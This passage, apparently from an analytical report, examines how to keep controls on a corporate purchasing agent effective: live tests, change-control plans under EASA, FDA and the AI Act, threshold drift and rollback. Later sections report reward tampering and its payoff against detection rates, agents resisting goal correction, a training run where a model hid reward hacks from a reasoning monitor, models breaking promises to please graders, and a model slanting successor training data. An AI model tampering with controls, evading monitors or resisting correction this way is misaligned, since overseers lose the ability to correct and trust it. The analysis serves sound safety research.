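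These checks don't protect against a bad policy with a valid signature. If the finance director signs a cap that is too high, say €50,000, the payment service allows a €40,000 order and the assessor's recomputation gives the same result.

### Testing the live control

Regular tests can find faults that fingerprints miss. NIST's catalogue also includes a control, reproduced in STIGViewer's *Security and Privacy Function Verification*, under which organisations verify that security functions work correctly and alert someone when a test fails. The company could submit a €501 order to a test supplier once a day, at varying times. The order should wait for approval. If it goes through without approval, the payment service should stop all orders until someone has found the cause. This test would detect a disconnected limit like Knight's on the first day.

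The company can also use the same test orders to check the log. If it submitted 20 of them in March and the log contains only 19, the log is incomplete, even if its hashes are valid. The test orders must look ordinary to the payment service. Otherwise, a faulty or manipulated service could handle them correctly and wrongly let others through.

Dobrin and Chmiel run a broader test every day that sends requests, 570 at the last count, to the live kernel and compares the answers with the expected ones. This test found the nine differences in the rewritten kernel. An earlier check had missed them, partly because it used only a sample. Sampling is risky when faults are rare, because a check that draws a tenth of the requests at random has nearly a 40% chance of missing all nine faulty ones.

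A test shows only how a control behaved when the test was run. A test order at nine o'clock can't reveal that the cap was raised at 10:20 and lowered again at 10:30. A complete record of changes can cover the time since the test. If the cap worked at nine and the record shows no change to the settings or the software since then, the cap should still work at noon.

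## Systems that keep learning after approval

A fingerprint check treats every change as a fault. That works for a spending cap, but not for a system that a company bought because it learns. For example, a company might put a filter in front of its purchasing agent to block harmful requests, such as a message that poses as a supplier and asks for payment to a new bank account. A scoring model rates each request from 0 to 1, and the filter blocks any that score 0.8 or more. Fraudsters keep changing their wording, so the scoring model retrains every month on new examples. A ban on all change would forbid this retraining, so the company could comply only by switching off the learning.

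An authority can either freeze the system at approval and review each later version before anyone uses it, or approve a range of changes in advance and let the system change within that range without further approval.

### Freezing the system

EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, has chosen to freeze models during operation. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07). Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". Developers must retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled and documented process. Organisations must also monitor the model in service for drops in performance.

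These specifications are not yet law, and a second proposal still has to connect them to existing aviation rules. EASA also describes the restriction as its position "at this stage". In June 2026 it released a new draft of its technical guidance that covers reinforcement learning and operations with no person present (EASA, 2026). Covering reinforcement learning does not in itself permit learning in flight, because a developer can finish the training before takeoff.

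Freezing a system keeps the tested version in use, so its fingerprint stays valid until the next release. But freezing the weights alone is not enough, because the purchasing agent could still change its behaviour by noting in its memory which suppliers deliver late. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a British engineering guide, recommends configuration control, meaning that nobody changes a component without a record and a review. The guide applies this to data, operating systems and third-party code as well as the AI algorithm.

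A frozen model also goes out of date. If the filter catches 95% of harmful requests in January, it may catch fewer in December because fraudsters have found new wording. A conference paper by EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask how an organisation will detect such "data drift" after deployment. The approved version may also have learned from too few examples. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, point out that developers of medical software can obtain a much more representative sample of patients only after deployment. Freezing therefore works best where conditions change slowly and a wrong update could kill people, as in aviation, and works badly against opponents who adapt every month.

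### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to approve only "locked" algorithms for medical devices. Since December 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to make significant changes to a device without a new application if they follow an FDA-authorised plan. The FDA's current guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the method for making and testing them, and their expected effects. The December 2024 version explains these parts in detail and illustrates them with hypothetical devices.

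One example is an intensive care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain its model to reduce false alarms. Its plan for doing so begins with a description of modifications, which states this aim and sets a limit. The monitor's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, may not fall more than a stated margin below that of the original device. The description also states how often the model will be updated, whether software or people will install the updates, and whether all hospitals will get the same version. The FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

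The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The manufacturer sets the pass criteria beforehand and keeps the test data away from the people developing the model. If a version fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the cause, it records the failure and does not release that version. It may repeat the test if the failure was unrelated to the plan. In the last part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect.

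The FDA will also consider plans that let software install updates automatically. It suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for such updates, and it takes each device's risks into account.

A plan does not cover every change the manufacturer might want to make. In the FDA's example, the retrained monitor turns out to predict instability before it begins. This is an improvement, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new submission before it can market the device for that purpose. It will probably also need one if it makes a listed change without following the protocol, and it generally needs one to change the plan itself. A manufacturer that departs from its plan can face seizure of its devices or a court order. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) confirms that the current version of the guidance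 still distinguishes covered changes from those that need a new submission.

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it with a change control plan in February 2020, almost three years before the law expressly provided for such plans.

### Article 43(4) of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification" (*Article 43.4*, reproduced by myctrl.tools). For systems that continue to learn, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the initial assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the initial assessment must have covered the change.

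Suppose an AI system controls pressure in a town's gas network, and its documentation allows it to learn a pressure ceiling between 3.8 and 4.2 bar. It may raise the ceiling from 4 to 4.1 bar without a new assessment. Raising it to 5 bar falls outside the exception and is probably a substantial modification, since it affects whether the system still meets the Act's safety requirements. But the legal consequence comes after the pressure has risen, because Article 43(4) determines when a provider needs a new assessment and does not itself require a mechanism that stops the system at 4.2 bar.

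Providers also have a reason to describe the range broadly. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, calls the breadth of the initial assessment a strategic choice. A provider that documents a range of 3 to 6 bar will rarely need a new assessment, but it has to show that the system is safe over the whole range. CERRE argues that changes from learning must stay within the limits of the risk assessment, so a broad description should not help a provider whose risk assessment is narrow.

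The AI Act differs most from the American approach in who approves the plan. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the device can use it. Under Article 43(2) of the AI Act, providers of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those for gas supply, assess their own systems. The gas controller can't widen its own range, but no one outside the provider has to agree to that range before the system goes on sale. Annex IV of the Act requires a description of the technical solutions that keep a learning system compliant, but the provider chooses them, while the FDA expects a test with fixed pass criteria for every update.

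A customer's change to an AI system may also count as a substantial modification. In one of CERRE's hypothetical cases, a retailer uses an AI system to rank job applicants, and its HR department lowers the score needed for the shortlist through the vendor's settings screen. This may change the risk to applicants even though the code and training data stay the same. If the change is a substantial modification, the retailer becomes the system's provider and takes on the provider's duties. The EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on which changes qualify.

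### The rule in formal terms

Let *p* be the current parameter values and *p′* the proposed new ones. Under pre-approval, the authority approves a set *S* of permitted values and a test *T*.

A learning system may update itself only if the updated version is in a permitted set and passes a required test. The system may not change the set or the test.

The company's filter has a threshold *p*, now 0.8. Suppose the finance director approves a range of values *S*, from 0.7 to 0.8. The test *T* uses 1,000 known harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones. A new threshold passes if the filter catches at least 940 of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks at most 20 of the harmless ones.

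| Proposed threshold | In *S*? | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Yes | 960 | 14 | Allowed |
| 0.72 | Yes | 968 | 35 | Refused, fails *T* |
| 0.82 | No | 942 | 8 | Refused, outside *S* |

The threshold of 0.82 in the last case is refused even though it passes the test, because a test covers only the requests it contains and the finance director may not want to rely on it alone for a looser filter. The ban on changing *S* and *T* is just as important. A learner that could edit *S* would add 0.82, and one that could edit *T* could replace the difficult test requests with easy ones. A component outside the learner therefore has to run the test and install the update, much as the payment service decides on the agent's orders.

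The rule is harder to apply to the scoring model itself. A threshold is one number, but even a small neural network has thousands of weights, and nobody can list the safe combinations. The FDA's plans describe permitted kinds of change, such as retraining on more data of the same type, instead of permitted values. The Machinery Regulation limits changes by their consequences, barring hazardous changes during a machine's learning phase. In both cases, *S* does little to determine whether a particular set of weights is allowed, and most of the protection comes from *T*.

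### When a fixed threshold changes its effect

Suppose the finance director keeps the threshold at 0.8 and lets only the scoring model retrain. The approved model gives 950 of every 1,000 harmful requests a score of at least 0.8, so the filter catches 95% of them. After retraining, the model scores many of the same requests slightly lower. For example, a request that used to score 0.83 now scores 0.77. Only 800 of the 1,000 now reach the threshold.

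| | Approved model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Harmful requests caught per 1,000 | 950 | 800 |
| Harmful requests missed per 1,000 | 50 | 200 |

Four times as many harmful requests get through, although nobody has changed the threshold. The settings file still has its approved fingerprint, and the log correctly shows no change. The strictness of a 0.8 threshold depends on the model that produces the scores. If a vendor can retrain that model without the finance director's agreement, the vendor in effect decides how strict the filter is.

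The company can avoid this by treating the threshold and the scoring model as a single parameter *p*, so that a change to either one triggers the test. The retrained model would then fail, since it catches 800 harmful requests and *T* requires 940. The company could also send the live filter 20 known harmful requests a day. The approved model would miss one of them on average, and the retrained model would miss four. An alarm set to go off at four or more misses would detect the retrained model on 59% of days and give a false alarm about once every two months with the approved model.

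The same thing can happen between products from different companies. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another monitors for deterioration afterwards. The second system uses a stricter alarm threshold for patients the first rated high-risk. The first system's provider then recalibrates it on newer data, under a plan declared in advance, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. But the second system's designers validated it on the old ratings. If a patient who would have been rated high-risk is now rated low-risk, the second system applies a looser threshold and may raise the alarm too late.

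The first provider has followed its plan and the second has changed nothing, so perhaps neither needs a new assessment. Only the hospital can see both systems. It could require suppliers to give notice of updates, and it could test the whole chain before accepting an update, but many hospitals may not have the test cases and staff for this.

### Many small updates

The scoring model's catch rate could also fall to 80% gradually. Suppose the test compares each new version with the current one and allows the catch rate to fall by one percentage point if something else improves. Every month the catch rate falls by one point, but the model wrongly blocks slightly fewer harmless requests, so each update passes. After 15 months the filter catches 80% of harmful requests instead of 95%, a change that the finance director never reviewed and would have refused.

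Feng and colleagues call this "bio-creep", a term from drug testing, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the one it replaces. They analyse two simple approval policies. One compares every proposed version with the current version, as in the example, and the other compares it with the version the authority first approved. The second policy would stop the filter's decline at 94%, but it would also allow a model that had improved to 98% to drop back to 94% in a single update, raising the misses from 20 to 60 per 1,000.

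The FDA recommends testing each update against both the original device and the last modified version. This prevents a sudden drop in performance. If each update can lose at most one percentage point, a model at 98% could fall only to 97% in one update, but it could still fall to 94% in four. To preserve earlier improvements, the company could compare each version with the best one so far, though a version that scored well by luck would then block good updates.

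Any test on a limited sample sometimes gives the wrong answer, so a bad version can pass by luck. If a test has a 5% chance of passing a version that should fail, and the company tests 20 such versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, simple approval policies regularly let accuracy deteriorate. They also designed policies that limit errors over the whole series of tests, in part by setting a total permitted chance of error and giving each test a share of it. For example, a total of 5% split evenly over 20 tests leaves 0.25% for each. Such a strict test needs more data to recognise a real improvement, but in the simulations these policies approved almost as many beneficial updates as the simple ones.

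That result assumes that patients and data sources stay the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier guarantees fail when the data change over time. For example, fraudsters who read last year's filter rules will change their requests. The test therefore needs fresh examples, and because the learner may not change *T*, the authority has to supply or approve them. If the authority approved *T* once and never reviewed it, *T* would eventually test the filter against fraud that nobody attempts any more.

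Sometimes the outcomes needed to evaluate an update arrive only after many more updates have been released. Feng and colleagues mention a blood test for the early detection of cancer, which was judged by whether a doctor diagnosed cancer within 30 months. With monthly updates, the developer would release 30 new versions before it had complete results for the first. A limit on the number of updates helps here because it doesn't depend on measuring performance. The authority could require a full review after every third update, regardless of interim test results.

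US law also limits drift from one product to the next. Manufacturers can get many new devices cleared by showing that the devices are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare its new device with the version that the FDA originally authorised. It can use the changed version for comparison only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later submission.

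### Going back to an earlier version

If an update turns out badly, the company can restore an earlier version. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they have criteria and a plan for such a rollback. The company could have the payment service restore the previous scoring model whenever the filter misses more than 60 of 1,000 test requests. The learner must not be able to alter that criterion or delete the stored versions.

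A rollback does not undo what happened before the company noticed the problem. If 1,000 harmful requests arrive each month and the filter misses 200 instead of 50, an additional 150 will reach the purchasing agent if the company takes a month to notice. The company then has to find those requests and check what the agent did in response.

Rollback is least effective against slow drift. After 15 updates that each lower the catch rate by one percentage point, restoring the previous version raises it only from 80% to 81%. To undo the whole decline, the company would have to restore the original model, which was not trained on the past 15 months of fraud and may no longer catch 95%. The company can check this before an emergency by running the original on current test requests every month, alongside the version in use.

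## Controls trained into the model itself

A company can test, replace or roll back the filter in front of its purchasing agent without changing the agent. The developer may also have trained the agent's model to refuse to buy stolen goods, report its mistakes honestly and accept the finance director's decisions. These learned controls are in the same weights that let the model compare prices and write emails.

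### No separate setting to lock

The €500 cap is one number in one file, so the company can restrict access to the file, store its fingerprint and log every change. A learned refusal isn't stored in one place that the company can protect this way. Each training example slightly adjusts a very large number of weights, and examples of refusing adjust many of the same weights as examples of bargaining. Researchers can find patterns inside a model that are associated with refusing, but those patterns depend on weights that also affect other behavior. Nobody can yet lock the refusals while continuing to train the rest of the model.

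The company can lock all the weights together, and a matching fingerprint then shows that nobody has retrained the model, but not how the model will behave. With the same weights, a model that refuses requests about stolen laptops in English may comply with requests about stolen copper in Polish.

Training for an unrelated purpose can also weaken a learned control. In *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, Wibowo and Polyzos (2026) warn that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, can severely undermine its safety training with very few examples. Suppose the company fine-tunes its agent on 300 past orders, none involving a refusal, to teach it the house style. The agent may then refuse less often, even though nobody tampered with it, and the company can notice the change only by running the same refusal tests before and after. Wibowo and Polyzos recommend external guardrails as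 a backstop for such failures.

### When tampering pays

Developers train agents partly by reward, so training can encourage an agent to remove a control if doing so increases its reward. Suppose a task gives 10 points for success, and the agent succeeds 40% of the time with a control in place and 70% of the time without it. Removing the control raises the agent's average reward from 4 points to 7.

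Suppose the developer deducts 5 points whenever it catches the agent tampering. If the chance of detection is *q*, tampering earns 7 − 5*q* points on average, which is more than 4 whenever *q* is below 60%.

The break-even detection rate is the gain divided by the penalty. With a penalty of 2 points, tampering raises the model's expected reward even if the developer catches it every time. With a penalty of 30, it no longer does once the detection rate reaches 10%. The developer can also cancel the task's reward when it detects tampering. Tampering then earns an average of 7 − 12*q* points, and the original penalty of 5 is enough to remove the gain once the detection rate reaches 25%.

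A very large penalty still applies only to tampering that the developer catches, so training with it also favours agents that tamper without getting caught. Outside enforcement instead reduces the expected gain from tampering. If only one attempt in ten to remove the control succeeds, the expected gain falls from 3 points to 0.3, and a penalty of 5 deters attempts once the chance of detection exceeds 6%. If no attempt can succeed, the expected gain is zero.

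This arithmetic matters even if the agent never does it, because training strengthens whatever earned more reward. The arithmetic also leaves out any benefit the agent might see in the control. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an agent that is certain of both its goal and its competence. For such an agent, a human veto is only a risk to the goal, so even a benevolent goal gives it some reason to make vetoes less likely. It could do so without hurting anyone, for example by influencing the people who hold the veto.

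The result can reverse for an agent that thinks it may be wrong. Suppose the agent sees a 10% chance that it has misunderstood the task, in which case the control would prevent a loss of 40 points. The control is then worth 4 points to the agent, more than the 3 it would gain by removing the control. This works only if the agent's doubts are realistic and its overseers make reasonably good decisions. Clark acknowledges that people disagree about how many real systems have settled goals.

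### Agents that could rewrite their own goals

An agent that can modify itself might change the goal as well as the control. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, modelled an agent that chooses two things at each step, an action and the utility function it will have next. A utility function is a formula that scores how well things are going. The paper compares three ways in which such an agent could evaluate its future:

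- A hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but does not foresee that a modification will change its later actions.
- A realistic agent uses its current utility function and does foresee the change.

One of the paper's examples is a chess program that finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to the maximum, whatever happens on the board. Suppose it now wins half its games, scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and weights each game 10% less than the one before. The weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so its expected total is 5. Suppose also that after using the bug it would stop trying and lose every game.

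| Agent | Expected total if it keeps its goal | Expected total if it changes its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal because its future self will score every defeat as a success. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change because it expects to go on playing as before, and it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent takes into account the games its changed self would lose, so it keeps its goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts out acting optimally makes only modifications that are harmless as judged by its original goal, which may include rewriting its code to run faster.

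The proof is less reassuring for the company. If the developer has mistakenly given the purchasing agent the goal of placing as many orders as possible, a realistic agent has a reason to resist correction, because the corrected agent would place fewer orders. Everitt, Filan and colleagues list this as an open problem. The result also protects only the agent's goal, which does not include company controls such as the €500 cap. A realistic agent that wants to place more orders therefore has good reason to raise the cap.

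### Tampering with the reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines agents that interfere with the process that rewards them. An agent can alter the program that calculates its reward or feed that program false information. A self-driving car feeds its reward program false information if it exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived.

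The analysis uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows lead from an agent's decisions through their effects to its reward. An agent can have an incentive to influence something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a path from one of its decisions to its reward. Such a path doesn't guarantee that the agent has the incentive.

In the paper's main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want only diamonds there, but at first the program rewards rocks. The agent can visit a user who corrects the program, or step on two tiles that switch the reward for each object between −1 and +1. A standard agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it receives 3 points, although the intended score is 1 − 2 = −1.

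The obvious remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward program. The result then depends on whether the agent plans for later changes to that program. If it plans for them, it avoids both the tiles and the user, keeps the faulty program and goes on gathering rocks, much like the realistic agent that resists correction. If it plans as though the program will never change, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles, so the user corrects the program and the agent gathers diamonds.

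In another design, the agent treats the right reward as unknown and the user's instructions as evidence about it. The agent wants informative evidence, so it willingly consults the user. It might also want too much information, and the paper gives the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. The same doubt applies to the company's payment service, so a design that removes the agent's incentive to tamper would be a useful second defence.

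### Where language models may not fit the theory

Both papers assume an agent that maximises a defined quantity. A language model has no separate utility function that its developer could inspect. The developer uses a reward during training, but the finished model normally runs without one. The 2019 paper covers only whether training rewards the right thing, not whether the trained model adopts that aim. It also models agents that learn while they are in use, whereas developers train most language models in separate phases.

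The 2016 paper assumes that the agent knows what each self-modification will do. But Bosch's coding agent deleted two rules and told its user to expect a prompt that apparently never came, so it may have misjudged the effect of a very simple change. The theory also assumes that an agent's goals stay the same unless the agent changes them, but in July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents adopted goals from other agents.

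The 2019 results also assume that the reward program affects the world only through the agent's actions. The paper's counterexample is an agent that changes its reward program to convince others that it will cooperate. Commercial models may also violate this assumption, because customers choose a model partly by what its developer says it trained the model to do. The theorems are therefore more useful for identifying conditions to check than for predicting how a language model will behave.

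### A penalty that taught silence

Many developers monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Dragan and Popa described a training run in which Google accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to this written reasoning. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

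Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

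The penalty made hacks harder to see but did not make them rarer. If the signs in the solutions are a good measure of hacking, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

The run was small and did not contribute to any product. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline in those mentions. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

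Suppose a monitor catches every hack that the reasoning mentions and no others. Its detection rate would fall from about 89% to 64%, even though nobody had changed its code, its alert threshold or the list of people it notifies. In the worked example with a penalty of 5 points, tampering becomes worthwhile when detection falls below 60%, and a little more training of this kind would bring the rate below that level. An attestation of the monitor would show nothing wrong, because the change is in the model whose reasoning the monitor reads.

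Other kinds of training can have similar effects. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues warn that the usefulness of written reasoning may be fragile under different training methods and data. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* describes a model that had to keep track of coin flips while a penalty unrelated to safety discouraged long reasoning. The model began to use abbreviations that no longer showed clearly what it was thinking about.

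Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not be enough either. Research listed by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, suggests that a model trained to produce safe-looking answers may learn to make its reasoning look safe too. Developers therefore have to test their monitors against each new version of the model, using known shortcuts that they can confirm without relying on the model's own account.

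### Models that side with their grader

A model can also behave well only because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour. In ordinary tests it looks the same as a model that does what its developer intends, because both give the answer the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about their graders.

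The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards completing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers used training to convey the grader's preference because a model that read it in the prompt might disbelieve it or realise it was being tested.

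They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended largely on what it thought the grader wanted. Across 14 coding evaluations of harmless style choices, the models also sided increasingly with the grader over users and developers as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some tasks than in others. Training gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

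The documents may have made honesty more prominent in general, since both sets made the earlier version break fewer promises. The results also don't show how often a released model breaks promises, because developers normally add safety training. But that training may not solve the problem. A model that correctly guesses what the grader wants gets full reward, so training puts no pressure on it to change why it behaves well. The model may learn only that graders reward honesty in one more kind of situation.

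For this kind of model, a belief about the grader works like a control parameter that nobody can lock and that training documents can change. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. If that is right, adding more kinds of tasks to training could make this weakness worse.

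### Does safety depend on staying correctable?

A developer that cannot lock a learned control needs to be able to repair it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that a system that modifies itself is safe only if it remains "teachable", meaning that after any modification it is allowed to make, people can still correct it and the correction carries over to new situations.

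A system can lose this property while behaving well. It may simplify its internal concepts until it can no longer represent the difference between persuading and deceiving, give corrections less and less weight compared with task reward, or reject any later modification that would make it easier to correct. Each of these can happen without hostility, as a result of the system improving its performance.

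Suppose the finance director corrects the purchasing agent in 50 cases where it trusted an unknown supplier because of a low price, and the company then tests it on 200 new cases. If the share of good decisions rises from 60% to 90%, the agent has learned something general, but if it rises only to 62%, the agent may have memorised the 50 cases. Wang and colleagues propose that a system reject any modification that lowers such a result below a set minimum, even if the modified version finds better prices.

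Wang and colleagues' experiment gives the argument little support. They trained one version of a simple classifier up to a limit and another well beyond it, then gave both the same correction. Before the correction, their accuracy was almost equal, at 91.7% and 91.5%. The correction raised accuracy by 0.50 percentage points in the limited version and 0.44 in the other. This 0.06-point difference is in the expected direction but much smaller than the reported spread of more than 0.3 points in each figure. Neither classifier modified itself. Wang and colleagues call the study a toy illustration and rest their case mainly on theory.

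With some outside controls, an agent's safety does not depend on its ability to learn. An agent that has become impossible to teach still cannot spend more than €500 without approval if the payment service enforces the cap. The company can also restore an earlier version of the agent if it kept one where the agent could not alter it. Wang and colleagues accept that hard limits are often the best immediate defence, but object that they don't help when rules or goals change. This objection is fair for behaviour that no outside component can enforce, such as how the agent weighs a supplier's reputation.

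Their proposal also needs outside enforcement. They point out that a test of correctability is useless if the system can rewrite the test, and suggest protecting it with hardware, an external approval system or a monitor that nobody can change during operation. The company also has to control who may give corrections, because someone else can use the same fine-tuning that lets a developer repair a refusal to remove it with a few examples. A model that learns readily from everyone is easy to corrupt as well as correct, so correctability makes a system safer only if a named authority controls the training.

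### Models that help train their successors

A model that helps train its successor can influence learned controls without changing its own weights. It may write training code, select examples or grade answers. A rule against self-modification does not cover this, because the successor is a different system. In October 2026, Google's safety report found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but it found that AI was automating some components of the work, with people still involved.

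The earlier theory suggests caution because a realistic agent, in the sense of Everitt, Filan and colleagues, expects to achieve more if later systems share its goals, and so has a reason to pass them on. Current models may not reason this way, but a model that favours whatever pleases a grader could still pass on that tendency unintentionally by giving high marks to answers that resemble its own.

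A model that selects training data for its successor can influence it in a way that is especially hard to notice. Suppose the model sorts a million candidate examples and discards 100,000 as low quality, including 2,000 that show an agent waiting for approval. Without those 2,000, the successor may wait for approval less reliably. A reviewer who reads only the kept examples will probably not notice what is missing. A random sample of 200 discarded examples would contain four of the 2,000 on average, and the chance of finding none is under 2%. The reviewer would still have to recognise that those examples belonged in the training data.

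The company that trains the successor can deny the older model control over the settings, as it would any other AI system. The older model may propose data and code, but people or separate software should hold the final tests, decide what counts as a pass and authorise the release. The tests should check whether the successor accepts correction as well as how it performs ordinary tasks, so that the company can detect a loss of correctability before the next generation depends on it. This separation prevents the older model from changing the pass mark, but it does not reveal tendencies that the tests don't measure.

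### What outside enforcement can replace

Outside enforcement can replace a learned control if the harm requires an action that another component can stop. A large part of the purchasing agent's risk comes from such actions.

| Learned control | Outside substitute | What the substitute misses |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within the budget | A cap in the payment service | Bad purchases within the cap |
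| Leaving salary files alone | No access to those files | Misuse of files the agent needs |
| Refusing harmful requests | A separate filter | Requests the filter doesn't recognise |
| Reporting payments honestly | The bank statement | Claims that no second record covers |
| Giving sound advice | A second opinion | Errors that both advisers share |

The filter is usually a trained model too, so the company has replaced one learned control with another. But the agent cannot change the filter, and the company can test and replace it separately from the agent.

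Advice is the hardest case because the harm can come from words that the agent is supposed to produce. Suppose the agent recommends a €5,000 maintenance contract but doesn't mention in its summary that the contract renews automatically for three years. The finance director approves it based on the summary. The payment service correctly pays the approved order, the log is complete, and every setting has its approved value. Outside enforcement could require the director's approval but could not ensure that the agent's summary was honest.

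The company can require the agent to attach the full contract, and software can check stated prices against the supplier's offer. But a person has to review the agent's judgement about whether a supplier is reliable enough to justify a higher price. If 5 of 100 recommendations are slanted and the director examines 10 at random, the director has a 42% chance of seeing at least one of the slanted ones. To raise that chance to 95%, the director would have to examine 45, and the agent would then save the company much less work.
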